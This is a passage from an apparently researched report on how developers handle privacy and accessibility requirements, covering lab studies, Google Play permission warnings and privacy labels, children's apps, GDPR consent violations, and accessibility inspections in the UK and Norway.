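The individual results suggest that writing to the expert helped. The four who did produced five fully compliant solutions out of 12. The six who didn't produced two out of 18, about the same rate as the group that had only the instruction. But three of the four who wrote also worked for almost the full five hours, and none of the other six did, so the four may have done better because they were more conscientious.

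A privacy expert who waits for questions will therefore probably hear only from a company's more careful developers. Two participants said they would consult an expert in real life but never wrote to the one available in the study. The expert would do better to contact developers before they start on a feature that uses personal data, though Horstmann and colleagues did not test this.

### Why prompting did less than it did for passwords

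When prompted, 12 of 20 students stored passwords securely. In the health app, however, prompting raised the number of fully compliant solutions only from one in 30 to three in 30.

Part of the gap comes from differences in scoring. In the password studies, any hashing counted as a pass, whereas a privacy solution had to cover every backup or every patient. The effect of prompting on password storage also looked smaller when solutions were scored against the stricter industry standard.

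The instructions also differed in how much they left to the developer. The instruction "Store the passwords securely" specifies what to protect and at which step, and developers can quickly find code to copy online. An instruction to comply with privacy rules leaves the developer to work out which parts of the app raise a problem, what the law requires there and how to build it. Only four of the 30 developers searched online for anything about privacy, and one of those four had not been given the privacy instruction.

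The amount of extra work probably mattered too. Hashing a password takes a few lines, but the advertising task needed a new consent system. Developers complied most often in the search task, where five of the six fully compliant solutions reused the app's permission system. Another developer who had noticed privacy problems admitted using ready-made functions that fetched all users, despite suspecting this "might not be the best idea". A ready-made function that returned only the users who had consented would have made the lawful version the easier one to write.

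Privacy can also conflict with the task itself. Asking for consent means fewer people will get the advertisement, whereas hashing a password doesn't stop anyone from logging in. Five developers thought the advertising task violated users' privacy and weren't sure a lawful version was possible. One prompted developer stopped halfway through it in disgust. In a company, the right response might be to refuse or to raise the matter with a manager, and several participants said they would do so, but they had no manager to ask in the laboratory.

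These explanations suggest replacing the general instruction with one for each task, such as "email only users who have agreed to advertising". Somebody has to work out the legal requirement first, but it doesn't have to be the developer.

### What ten developers per group can show

The 30 solutions in each group came from only ten people and are not independent, so it is safer to count the developers who produced at least one fully compliant solution. There was one in the group with no mention of privacy, three in the prompted group and five in the group with the expert. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives about a one-in-seven chance of a gap at least as large as one against five if the expert and the instruction had no effect. The gap between one and three could easily be chance.

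The study is therefore weak evidence about how much prompting or expert support helps, and its failure rate may not hold for developers elsewhere. All the participants worked in Germany, more than half were recruited through other participants or personal contacts, and their median experience was three years. Horstmann and colleagues call the study qualitative and don't claim the results generalise.

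The study is better evidence about how developers fail. The researchers had the code, the screen recordings and the developers' explanations, so they could see people recognise a privacy problem and leave it in place. Ten developers per group are enough to show that this happens under all three conditions, and that an available expert can go unused, which a company might not expect.

### Whose job is privacy?

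Hadar, Hasson and colleagues (2017) interviewed 27 developers, mostly software architects, in 2013 and 2014 for *Privacy by designers*. Seventeen said that handling privacy concerns was not their responsibility, and only six clearly said it was.

Most of the 27 participants defined privacy in terms of security, such as keeping hackers away from the data. Only one mentioned data minimisation. All of them had used encryption, but encryption doesn't limit what the company itself does with the data, such as selling customers' addresses. More than a decade later, 22 of the 30 developers in the health app study also brought up security measures when asked about privacy.

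Hadar and colleagues concluded that employers' expectations almost entirely determined how developers behaved. Ten participants described employers that supported privacy, for example with workshops or clear rules on how long to keep data. The other 17 felt their employers expected them to overlook it, sometimes against the company's own written policy. One said their company should delete old data but never did. Another sometimes questioned whether collecting certain data was legal but would "go along with the organization" when told to drop the matter.

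This conclusion fits the accounts, but interviews can't establish it. The researchers did not observe anyone's work, and people who neglect privacy have a reason to blame their employers. Developers who already care about privacy may also choose companies that do.

Engineers may value privacy and still dislike working on it. Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019), in *Engineering Privacy by Design*, interviewed six senior engineers and surveyed 124 others. On average, respondents rated the value of privacy work 4.18 out of 5 and their enjoyment of it 3.32. About 10% found it useless, while 40% did not like doing it. The interviewees said they lacked control and autonomy and found dealing with the legal world frustrating. The researchers recruited everyone through a conference on new technologies, so engineers who maintain ordinary business systems may feel differently.

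Both studies collected their evidence before the GDPR took effect, so they can't show how engineers responded to it. *Privacy in ERP Systems* (2026) describes interviews with developers and consultants who work on the software that companies use for orders, accounts and staff records. The GDPR strongly influenced their privacy practices, but they still had gaps in their knowledge and limited ability and motivation to follow it.

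### Lawyers, websites and chatbots

Developers who want to comply often struggle to understand the guidance. One participant in the health app study looked up part of the GDPR on health data and found it "very much legalese". Another wished that lawyers understood databases and network traffic. Some large companies employ privacy engineers to translate between the two professions, but research cited in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (Horstmann, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that the engineers' employers often wanted only basic compliance from them.

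In the second study, the team gave 30 freelancers a description of a fitness app with ten planted privacy problems. The freelancers had ten minutes to note problems and remedies from their own knowledge, then ten more with the web and another ten with ChatGPT. On average they noted 5.2 items unaided, then added 1.8 from the web and 9.9 from ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT average is misleading because some freelancers pasted whole answers into their notes, and one added 74 items this way. The medians were 4.5 items from ChatGPT and 5 from the freelancers' own knowledge. However, everyone worked unaided first, so obvious points were counted under their own knowledge and not again under the other two sources.

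The freelancers were good at spotting excessive data collection but often missed problems that depended on how the app used the data. Twenty-one talked about the app reusing people's data for advertisements or recommendations, but only one wrote it down as a problem. Eight worried about sharing users' locations, which could reveal where someone lives, and two wrote it down. ChatGPT tended to give general advice unless the freelancers asked about a specific problem. They used a version of GPT-4. Current models would probably do much better, but even a capable model needs information about how the company plans to use the data.

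Several participants in the health app study wanted worked examples instead of more legal text. One suggested an official design for a backup system, with the steps needed to store data lawfully. Researchers have proposed many such tools and guidelines, but *SoK*, a review of the field (Wijesundara, Warren and Arachchilage, 2025), reports that most are proofs of concept that nobody has evaluated in practice. The first database search returned 7,428 publications, and only 22 met the review's criteria, one of which was that developers or software students had tested the tool by using it themselves.

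## Privacy rules enforced by app stores

Developers who ignore data protection law may never hear from a regulator, but they can't easily reach phone users without Google Play or Apple's App Store. Google Play warns developers about privacy problems, requires them to declare what data their apps collect, and refuses to offer some apps. The evidence on each practice comes from real apps rather than laboratory tasks, but researchers didn't randomly assign the apps to different treatments, so other causes are hard to rule out.

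### Warnings about unusual permissions

An Android app needs permission to use the phone's camera, contacts or location. Developers sometimes request permissions their app doesn't need, for example because they copied the full list that came with a library. Without intervention, apps tend to request more permissions over time. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016) followed apps for 20 months and found that almost twice as many added permissions as removed them.

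Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an app needs a permission. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic et al., 2019) describes how Google addressed this by comparing each app with similar ones. The store's categories were too broad for this, since "Travel and Local" contains both navigation apps and hotel booking apps. Google therefore trained a model on apps' names, descriptions and categories, and on which apps people click on after viewing another. The model turns each app into a list of 200 numbers, and similar apps get similar lists. The lists for chess and checkers apps are close, for example, because the apps' descriptions share words such as "board" and "piece". Google then compares each app with the 150 to 200 apps whose lists are closest to its own.

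From August 2017, Google warned developers when their app requested a permission that fewer than 1% of apps in the comparison group used. It raised the threshold to 3% a year later. The warning appeared in a report that developers receive when they submit an app for testing. Google named the permission there and told developers that users prefer apps with fewer permissions and that unnecessary ones could make the app less visible in the store. Developers could ignore the warning, but it reappeared with the next version.

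By February 2019, Google had issued warnings about 19,215 apps, and the developers of 59% of them had removed at least one permission. This figure counts any permission, however. Developers removed only 5,725 (20%) of the 28,446 permissions that the warnings named. Even if each of those came from a different app, about half of the 11,289 apps that dropped a permission must have dropped only ones Google hadn't mentioned. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that the warning led developers to reconsider their whole list. That may be true of some, but developers also drop permissions for ordinary reasons, such as removing a feature. Two comparison groups give an idea of how often this happens:

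| Apps | Number | Removed a permission | Average number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual permissions, warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permissions, not warned | about 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual permissions | over 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

The apps in the second row are the fairer baseline because they had the same problem. By that comparison, the effect of the warning was 14 percentage points, and about three quarters of the warned apps that removed a permission would have done so anyway. Even that estimate may be too high, because the unwarned developers were the ones who didn't receive the testing report, and developers who do receive it may maintain their apps more actively. Still, 14 points is about 2,700 apps, which is a good result for an automatic message that developers could ignore.

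Developers' responses varied widely by permission. They removed 65% of flagged requests to see the accounts on a phone, but only 7% of flagged requests to use the camera. Many of those who kept the camera request probably needed it, and they were free to keep it after the warning.

### Labels that developers fill in themselves

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google Play followed in 2022. The developer answers a questionnaire about what data the app collects and why, and the store displays the answers on the app's page. The labels are self-declared, like the accessibility statements that public bodies publish about their websites.

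Li and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 iPhone app developers about their privacy labels and, according to *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), found that the developers had reported both too little and too much. According to *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), their mistakes included leaving out whole types of data, overlooking what other companies did with the data, and failing to report that data was linked to a user's identity. Twelve interviews can't show how common each mistake is, but larger studies also found errors in both directions. One of them, *Unpacking Privacy Labels* by Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, examined the labels of 1.1 million Android apps.

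Researchers can check a label by running the app and recording what it sends. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 5,000 Android apps. It found that 81% misrepresented their data practices, according to *PrivPRISM* (2026). *PrivPRISM* also cites a comparison of more than 100,000 apps available in both stores, in which 60% had labels that didn't match. The stores define some terms differently, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that one label is false.

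The newest measurements come from apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) recorded traffic from 247 apps and found that 188 (76%) broke at least one disclosure rule covering labels, privacy policies or a technical disclosure file. The labels alone accounted for 1,785 violations. In 658 cases the label contradicted what the app did, and in the other 1,127 it left something out. The headset has far fewer apps than the iPhone, so the rate may not apply to iPhone apps. But developers were evidently still getting labels wrong more than five years after Apple began requiring them.

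Many privacy problems in apps come from software development kits (SDKs), code packages from other companies that show advertisements or measure how people use an app. A developer can add one in an afternoon without finding out what data it transmits. Alomar, Reardon and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance*, tested 7,377 children's apps on Google Play in 2023 and found 828 that sent personal data. Of these, 491 had missing or faulty privacy labels: 284 had no label, 109 had a label stating that the app collected or shared no data, and the rest had incomplete labels.

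Alomar and colleagues also surveyed 53 developers of children's apps. Sixty percent had not used any tool to check what their app transmitted before filling in the label, and more than half worked at organisations that gave the questionnaire to non-technical staff. One developer admitted that "sometimes we choose at random" and wait to hear from Google Play. *Matcha* (2024) presents a code-editor plug-in that helps developers fill in the label, so that the job falls to someone looking at the code.

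A developer can also correct a false label without improving the app. The developers of five children's apps had falsely claimed on their labels that the apps encrypted data. They corrected the labels but left the data unencrypted. Between two rounds of tests a few months apart, the developers of 57 apps added missing disclosures, but the developers of 41 others stopped listing device identifiers on their labels even though the apps still sent them.

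### Children's apps and the threat of removal

US law requires apps for children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting many kinds of personal data. Alomar and Egelman (2022), in *Developers Say the Darnedest Things*, surveyed 50 organisations and 77 individuals who made children's apps, interviewed 27 developers, and tested their apps. They found that none of the 50 organisations' apps had a verifiable consent mechanism. About a quarter of the organisations put some features behind a simple question, such as a sum, that many children could answer.

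Many developers took Google's acceptance of an app as proof that it was legal. One said, "I am not liable because Google is checking". Of the 77 developers asked how they worked out which privacy laws applied to them, 36% said they relied mainly on Google Play, and 9% had consulted a lawyer. Eighteen claimed to know something about a privacy law that the researchers had invented. The developers worried more about removal from the store than about regulators, and 68% thought a regulator was unlikely to investigate them even if their apps had privacy problems.

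Some developers didn't know what data their apps collected. Twenty-two organisations said they complied by collecting no data, but 27% of these had apps that sent other companies advertising IDs, which let advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. One respondent wrote, "We never collect any data from users and we always use Admob for ads", apparently not counting the data collected by AdMob, Google's advertising service. These percentages are rough, since fewer than 3% of the developers invited to each survey answered.

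Relying on the store only makes sense if the store catches violations. After 2018, Google banned apps from collecting children's advertising IDs and limited children's apps to advertising SDKs on an approved list. Alomar and colleagues compared their 2023 results with results from 2018, when 5,855 children's apps were tested with similar methods. The share of apps sending advertising IDs fell from 59% to 8.8%, and the share sending the phone's location fell from 3% to 0.1%. In 2018, 40% of apps failed to encrypt their communications properly, while in 2023 fewer than 1% sent personal data unencrypted.

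These changes are far larger than those the permission warnings produced, but Google's rules may not be the only cause. American regulators took action against several companies in the same period. The 2018 sample also contained only apps enrolled in Google's programme for children's apps, while the 2023 sample included others, though this difference probably matters little. About 10% of apps with the programme's badge sent personal data, compared with 13% of apps without it (calculated from the 2023 figures). Because this gap is small, parents could learn very little from the badge, which signals a commitment to follow Google's rules.

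Some developers avoided the rules instead of following them. Alomar and Egelman found that many left the children's programme when Google told them they had broken its rules. One developer, whose app Google had removed, said it was easier to change the stated audience to 13 and above. In AppCensus' *Our children’s apps aren’t directed at children*, one of the researchers behind the 2018 tests says that many of the companies named in them similarly claimed their apps weren't directed at children. Alomar and colleagues partly accounted for this kind of avoidance by also searching for apps whose titles or descriptions included words such as "toddler" and "preschool".

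Even careful developers depended on the SDKs to respect their settings. Most advertising SDKs have a setting that marks an app as being for children. None of the apps that used this setting correctly with Vungle's SDK sent Vungle advertising IDs. But of the 34 apps that sent IDs to AdColony, 26 had switched on a setting of this kind. Both SDKs were on Google's approved list, which relied on SDK makers to certify themselves. Testing the SDKs would have been more effective than asking thousands of app developers to configure them, because one correction to an SDK can fix every app that adopts the new version.

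### Emailing developers about consent violations

For *Share First, Ask Later (or Never?)* (2021), Nguyen, Backes and colleagues opened Android apps from the German version of Google Play and didn't touch the screen, to see which apps shared personal data before the user had agreed to anything. Under the GDPR, an app needs consent before it sends personal data to an advertising company that uses the data for its own purposes. Of the 72,274 apps that worked in the test, 24,838 (34%) sent personal data to such companies without consent.

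The test missed apps that wait for the first tap before sharing data without permission, which lowers the measured rate. But the researchers chose most of the apps because they contained advertising or tracking code, which raises it. Among popular apps, which they didn't select this way, the rate was 29%.

Half of the offending apps sent data to Facebook. By default, Facebook's SDK treated users as having consented, so a developer who installed it without changing that setting broke the law. This unsafe default probably explains more of the violations than any wish to evade the GDPR.

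Nguyen and colleagues then notified 11,914 developers, and 448 replied, fewer than 4%. *Tracking in apps' privacy policies* (2021) reports a similarly low response from developers whose apps had no privacy policy. Developers can repair an app without answering an email, so the reply rate is a poor measure of whether notification works. Counting repaired apps is better, but only with a comparison group. In the 2023 tests of children's apps, 172 of the 828 apps that sent personal data stopped sending some of it within a few months, as their developers released new versions. If researchers had emailed the developers of all 828 apps between the tests, they could easily have attributed this 21% repair rate to their emails.

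### Who pays for a wrong warning

Rules backed by the threat of removal from the store seem to have changed apps the most. Permission warnings had a smaller effect, but it is easier to show that they caused it. There is little evidence that labels made apps collect less. To fill in a label, developers have to describe their app, and many can't do so accurately. With a permission warning, they learn about something they may not have noticed and see which line of code they could delete.

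Google's rejection messages were often less specific than its permission warnings. One developer told Alomar and Egelman about a message that blamed an SDK without naming it. The developer removed one SDK and resubmitted the app, and when Google rejected it again, removed another and resubmitted. Others complained about false alarms and said they couldn't reach anyone at Google who could explain the problem. Even so, 55% of the 77 people surveyed wanted app stores to do more to check apps for compliance, and 5% wanted them to do less.

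Mistakes do little harm when the developer can overrule the store. If a permission warning is wrong, the developer loses a few minutes reading it, and Google loses some credibility. Peddinti and colleagues set the first threshold at 1% partly because they feared that developers would learn to ignore frequent warnings. When a store wrongly refuses an app, the developer loses income until someone corrects the mistake, and small companies without lawyers are least able to argue. A false label that the store accepts harms the app's users, who usually don't find out.

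*Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (2025) studied campaigns in China in which the government and app stores flag apps for privacy violations. Developers who think a finding is wrong may themselves have to persuade the reviewers. Some companies cut the pay or bonuses of the engineers who wrote or tested the flagged code, even when the business model or the app's design contributed to the violation. Engineers at these companies have good reason to remove whatever triggers the check, whether or not it harms anyone.

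Google turns off its internal code-checking tools if they raise too many false alarms. App stores are under less pressure to be accurate, since few developers can do without them. A store could apply a similar standard by counting how many refusals developers successfully dispute. If a check is wrong too often, the store could have it warn developers instead of refusing their apps.

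## Accessibility law and the inspection of public websites

A council can publish a website without the kind of approval that an app needs from an app store, so accessibility regulators have to look for faults in websites that people already use. In the UK, government auditors send each owner a list of faults and check about 12 weeks later which ones the owner has fixed. Owners fixed more than half of the faults that auditors reported between 2022 and 2024, which is a good result given that most of the web fails to meet the requirement.

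### Low contrast and missing labels

Most accessibility laws refer to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a technical standard whose criteria a tester can check one by one. The criteria are divided into three levels, A, AA and AAA. UK law requires public bodies to meet the first two levels, which contain 55 criteria in the current version.

One criterion covers contrast, the difference in brightness between text and its background. The ratio runs from 1:1 for white text on white to 21:1 for black text on white, and level AA requires at least 4.5:1 for text of ordinary size. Pale grey text that looks elegant to a designer can be unreadable to someone with weak eyesight. The faint hints inside empty form boxes often fail this requirement, as does text placed over photographs.

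Missing labels mainly affect people who use a screen reader, which reads a page aloud. A sighted customer sees the word "Email" above an empty box and knows what to type. A screen reader can reliably connect the word to the box only if the developer has linked them in the code. Otherwise a blind customer may hear only that there is a box. When a form splits date of birth into three boxes, developers sometimes link the label to one and leave the other two without a name. These faults usually take minutes to fix once someone notices them.

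### The web without inspections

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, ran an automated checker on the home pages of the million most popular websites (WebAIM, 2019) and has repeated the test every year since. Nobody inspects most of these websites for accessibility, so the results give some idea of how accessible websites are without inspections.

| Average home page | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
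|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one detectable WCAG failure | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Detected errors | 59.6 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Page elements, such as links and images | 782 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Errors per 100 elements | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The share of failing pages fell by only about two percentage points in seven years. Developers seem to make fewer mistakes per page element, but pages have nearly doubled in size, so a disabled visitor meets almost as many barriers as before. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* reports that WebAIM blames much of the 2026 setback on this growing complexity.

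The share of failing pages is also a harsh measure, because a single fault makes a page fail. The share of form boxes without a proper label fell from 59% in 2019 to 34% in 2025 (WebAIM, 2025), but the share of pages with at least one unlabelled box fell only from 53% to 48%. Low contrast remained the most common failure, affecting 85% of pages in 2019 and 79% in 2025.

The true failure rate must be higher than any of these figures, because automated checkers miss most kinds of failure. In 2019 WebAIM estimated that they could detect only about a quarter, and thought that fewer than 1% of the home pages might fully meet the standard.

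Government home pages had 27% fewer errors than average in 2025, while shopping pages had 40% more. Governments often have stricter legal duties, but shops also fill their pages with pictures and advertisements, so this gap is weak evidence of the law's effect.

### How the UK inspects public websites

Regulations from 2018 require UK public bodies to meet WCAG and to publish an accessibility statement listing a website's known problems and whom to contact about them. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers inspections between January 2022 and September 2024. Auditors tested 1,203 websites and 21 mobile apps from bodies such as councils, hospitals, colleges and police forces.

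Auditors gave 1,151 of the websites a simplified test on a small sample of pages. They ran an automated checker, tried to reach every link and button with the keyboard alone, and enlarged each page to four times its normal size to see whether anything disappeared. They tested the other 52 websites and all the apps in detail against the full set of criteria, using screen readers and similar tools.

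The auditors then send the owner a report and normally allow 12 weeks for repairs, close to the 90 days that outside security testers often give software companies. Afterwards, they retest the issues in the report but don't look for new ones. They pass every case to an equality body, which in Great Britain is the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and recommend either no further action or possible enforcement.

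Only ten of the 1,151 websites in the simplified tests had no issues. Auditors found contrast failures on 77% of the websites, about the same as the 79% of home pages in WebAIM's 2025 data. The comparison is rough, because the auditors looked at several pages of each website and checked some things by hand, which gave them more chances to find a failure. Still, it suggests that several years of legal duty had not made contrast failures rare.

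### What the owners fixed

The auditors found 29,787 issues in all, counting repeated failures of the same kind on one page as a single issue.

| Result | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16,482 | 55.3% |
| Not fixed at the retest (simplified tests) | 3,693 | 12.4% |
| Not resolved (detailed and app tests) | 1,016 | 3.4% |
| Not retested (simplified tests) | 8,596 | 28.9% |

The Government Digital Service says it could not retest the last group because the owner had removed the page or had not replied. But 156 websites were still within their 12 weeks when the count ended. If the total includes their issues, at the average of 23 per website, they account for roughly 3,500 of the 8,596. Among the simplified-test issues that auditors did retest, owners had fixed 79%. The overall fix rate is probably between 55% and 79%, since owners who never reply have presumably fixed less than those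 who do.

Owners fixed 68% of the issues found in detailed tests and 84% of those found in app tests, compared with 53% of those found in simplified tests. The gap is partly because many of the simplified tests, unlike the detailed ones, were not yet complete. The detailed and app tests also focused on larger organisations, and auditors contacted owners before the detailed tests.

At the 12-week retest, only about a third of the websites in simplified tests were acceptable. After further correspondence, 70% of the completed cases (640 of 916) were acceptable. "Acceptable" includes websites whose owners had a short-term plan to fix the remaining issues, so neither figure is the share of websites that met the law.

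The rise from a third to 70% strongly suggests that auditors should keep writing to owners after the deadline, although the owners also had more time by then. In the previous monitoring period the final figure was 59%, and the Government Digital Service attributes part of the rise from 59% to 70% to the extra time its auditors spent on correspondence. However, the two periods covered different kinds of owner. According to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021* (2021), the earlier inspections concentrated on larger organisations.

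Some owners ignored the auditors until they heard that their case was going to the equality body, and 6% never replied. Referral was a fairly mild threat. The auditors recommended possible enforcement in 310 cases, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission reported sending first letters to only 98 public bodies since the start of 2022. Most of the owners in the 310 cases had therefore probably not received a letter, especially since some of the letters may concern earlier inspections. Of the 98 bodies, 68 complied without enforcement, and the Commission was still dealing with the others.

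### Would owners have made the repairs anyway?

The Government Digital Service concludes that monitoring gets public bodies to fix their accessibility issues. It has no control group of websites that auditors tested without telling the owners, so it can't measure how many issues would have disappeared without a report.

Some website faults would have disappeared anyway, because owners redesign pages and delete old ones for their own reasons. About a fifth of the children's apps that sent personal data improved within a few months without an email campaign. A similar share of website faults might disappear in 12 weeks, though websites and apps change at different speeds.

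Even so, the inspections probably caused most of the repairs. The accessibility of the web as a whole hardly improves from one year to the next, so owners would be unlikely to have fixed more than half of the listed problems so soon after receiving the list if the inspections had no effect.

It is harder to tell which part of the inspection led to the fixes. In the Government Digital Service's *How organisations respond to accessibility monitoring* (2023), a digital officer at Northumberland National Park said that the web developers hadn't realised the errors were accessibility issues, so the list of errors gave them information they lacked. A communications manager at another organisation already knew about the problems, but work on them was slow until the audit "gave us a specific deadline". These accounts are likely to be more favourable than average because the inspectors chose whom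 to interview. Still, they suggest that website owners can need either information or pressure.

The auditors could measure how many repairs their reports cause quite easily, because they already put most organisations on their lists in random order. They could test 100 websites, hold back the reports for a random half, and retest all 100 after 12 weeks. Disabled visitors to the 50 websites whose reports were held back would wait 12 weeks longer for repairs.

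### When the auditors came back

A website can pass a retest and deteriorate again within a year. To find out how often this happens, the auditors reinspected a random sample of websites they had inspected in 2020 or 2021. For 47 websites, they could compare two simplified tests.

The average number of issues per page had fallen from 3.3 to 2.0, and three websites had no issues, compared with none the first time. Owners also reacted better to the second report. Within 12 weeks 59% had fixed everything, up from 43%. The final recommendations were less encouraging:

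| First inspection | Second: no further action | Second: possible enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| No further action | 17 | 6 |
| Possible enforcement | 6 | 18 |

In each round, 23 of the 47 websites were acceptable, because as many got worse as got better. The recommendation also depends on the accessibility statement, which may be why some owners who had fixed every issue still faced possible enforcement.

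Of the 23 websites that did well the first time, 17 did well again, but only six of the 24 that did badly recovered. An organisation's response to one inspection therefore predicts its response to the next fairly well, perhaps because its budget and management stay the same.

The fall from 3.3 to 2.0 issues per page is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the auditors changed their methods in the meantime and some owners replaced the whole website. The comparison also doesn't separate old faults that returned from new ones. General progress in web design over two years or more could also explain some of the improvement, so the lack of a control group matters more here than for the 12-week retest.

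The auditors saw knowledge of accessibility disappear when staff left or changed jobs. Two organisations that had answered the first report didn't answer the second. If the one employee who knew to label form fields has left, the next version of a form may have no labels. An organisation that puts the repair into a shared page template depends less on anyone's memory. Redesigns generally made the websites more accessible, but some public bodies still commissioned new websites without considering accessibility.

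### Out-of-date accessibility statements

Accessibility statements are self-declarations, like the privacy labels in app stores, but UK auditors check them. When the auditors first looked, 85% of the websites and apps had a statement, and 97% had one afterwards. Among websites in simplified tests, only 8% had a fully compliant statement at first, and 65% had one at the end.

Some organisations had copied the government's sample accessibility statement without filling in their own details. Others had left out problems that the auditors then found. Although the law requires a yearly review, many statements were out of date and promised repairs by dates that had passed. A blind visitor who reads such a statement can't tell whether the problem still exists.

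Organisations can also use the statement to claim that a repair would be a "disproportionate burden", which exempts them from making it if the cost is unreasonable. They made this claim for 17% of websites in simplified tests, 37% in detailed tests and 57% of apps. Some claims were probably fair, since making an app work with a keyboard can mean rebuilding large parts of it. But the law requires organisations to assess costs and benefits before making the claim, and the auditors found that they often hadn't.

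### Norway's deadline

Norwegian public bodies have to complete their accessibility statements on a central website, which shows how they respond to a deadline. *Norway's Monitoring Report for the EU Web Accessibility Directive (WAD) 2024* (2024), by the country's accessibility regulator, Uu-tilsynet, counts 535 completed statements in December 2022 and 4,563 in February 2023, when the duty took effect. Uu-tilsynet had not yet begun the regular inspections that the directive requires, so the deadline alone was enough to produce thousands of statements.

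The websites changed much more slowly. *An Analysis of Web Content Accessibility of Municipality Websites* (2022) tested 356 Norwegian municipal websites and found none acceptable, with about 40 violations on each. *Does the law make a difference?* (Inal and Torkildsby, 2025) tested all the municipal websites with WebAIM's checker in 2022, just after the deadline in 2023, and again in 2024. The number of detected issues fell significantly, but most of the websites still had violations a year after the deadline.

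This study has no control group either, since the rules applied to every municipality. But general progress on the web probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the share of failing home pages in WebAIM's data fell only from 96.8% to 95.9% over the same period. Norway has had accessibility rules since 2014, so the study measures the effect of tightening the law rather than introducing it.

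An earlier survey by Uu-tilsynet comes closer to having a comparison group. Norway's original rules applied at first only to new websites, and these scored better than older, exempt ones. Some of that difference must be due to age, since a newer website probably uses better tools regardless of the law.

Norwegian public bodies reported in their statements that they met 82% of the criteria that applied to them. The 255 websites in Uu-tilsynet's automated trial averaged 91 out of 100. Neither figure means that most websites comply. The automated score is based on the share of page elements that pass, so a website with adequate contrast in 96 of every 100 pieces of text would score 96 for contrast while failing the criterion. The public bodies judged themselves more strictly on contrast. Their average automated score was 96, but a third of the statements listed a contrast failure.

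High scores also don't guarantee that people can use a website. Inal, Shalawadi and Papachristos (2026), in *Legally Mandated, but Still Inaccessible*, surveyed 294 people aged 55 to 90 about Norwegian online services and ran an automated checker on typical examples. Average scores ranged from 92.7 to 97.9, yet 26% of respondents said complexity kept them from using such services more, and 11% mentioned small print or other visual difficulties. Many of the other complaints, such as worries about data security, fall outside WCAG, so they are not evidence that the checker missed violations. But the survey was online, so it will have missed the people with the greatest difficulties.

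### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act extends similar duties to private companies. Since June 2025 it has covered certain consumer services, including online shops, banking and e-books. Service providers with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt, according to ZeroRaised's *European Accessibility Act for SaaS* (2026). Wilson's *EAA* (2026) points out that the Act applies based on where customers are, so an American shop that sells to customers in Germany has to comply.

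Fines under the Act appear to have been rarer than many commentators expected. *European Accessibility Act 2026* (Satish M, 2026) reports no published fines in the enforcement trackers seventeen months after the Act took effect. *The European Accessibility Act, 15 Months In* (Davis, 2026) describes fewer penalties than forecast and a few court cases with opposite outcomes. Both articles appeared on the blogs of businesses with an interest in web work. These businesses gain when their customers fear a fine, so their reports of weak enforcement are fairly credible.

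The clearest case so far is a June 2026 ruling against the French supermarket chain Carrefour. A court in Caen gave the company six months to make its shopping website and app accessible, with a penalty of €500 for each day of delay, according to TIC's en la Web's *El 71% de accesibilidad no te salva* (2026). Carrefour had argued that it already met 71% of the French standard, but the court held that the law requires an accessible result, not just effort. A year's delay would cost about €180,000, very little for one of Europe's largest retailers, though the publicity may cost it more.

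It is too early to say whether the Act has made websites more accessible. In WebAIM's first test after the Act took effect, the share of failing home pages rose, but the sample is global and would not show a modest improvement in Europe. In the US, the government has postponed its deadline for state and local government websites to 2027 and 2028, which may encourage website owners to wait.

### Why accessibility work comes late

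*Practitioner Views on Mobile App Accessibility* (Indika, Kazman and Peruma, 2026) reports a survey of 110 app developers in 43 countries, 65% of whom called accessibility very or extremely important. Only 19 knew WCAG, though most knew Apple's or Google's own guidelines. The researchers found the developers through LinkedIn and didn't pay them, so people with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to answer.

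When Indika and colleagues asked at what stage developers test for accessibility, the testing phase received 31 answers, development 28, and the period just before release 18. Nine developers considered accessibility from the start of a project, six tested throughout, and seven never tested. One of the seven had worked for a very large American company where accessibility "was never really brought up". Another developer said that teams usually finish the screens and the business logic without thinking about accessibility, so adding it means redoing the work. The timing of security work follows much the same pattern.

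Ten developers had never built accessibility features into an app. Four of them said nobody had required it, and one blamed the lack of a requirement from the product team. This resembles what the unprompted freelancers said about password storage, and a requirement in the task description might help here too. But these are only ten people's explanations of their own behavior, and the missing requirement may have been an excuse.

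The law requires public bodies to make their websites accessible, but often only in general terms. In Uu-tilsynet's *Digital inclusion in practice* (2024), more than 90% of Norwegian public bodies said they knew the accessibility rules, but fewer than half fully understood them. In an anonymous survey of 276 inspected organisations in the UK, 53% named funding as a barrier, 53% awareness of the regulations, 45% training and 33% a lack of support from leaders. In the same survey, 71% thought the inspection had prompted their organisation to act. The figure is probably lower for inspected organisations as a whole, because those that ignored the auditors are unlikely to have filled in the survey.

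The person who receives the auditors' report often can't fix the faults. In all three organisations that the Government Digital Service interviewed, the report went to someone in communications or digital content, who had to pass the technical faults to web developers. One organisation's agency fixed them quickly, while another organisation had to wait until its supplier could fit the work in. Northumberland National Park plans to make accessibility a key part of the contract for its next website, so that the developers know about the requirement before they write any code.

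## Security workshops, company mandates and bonuses in development teams

After a website is repaired, the same faults can return at its next redesign if its developers don't change how they work. Companies have tried to change how whole development teams work by holding workshops, making a security process compulsory and rewarding results. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys in which people describe their own work. Only an experiment with bonus points measured the code itself.

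### Six hours of workshops

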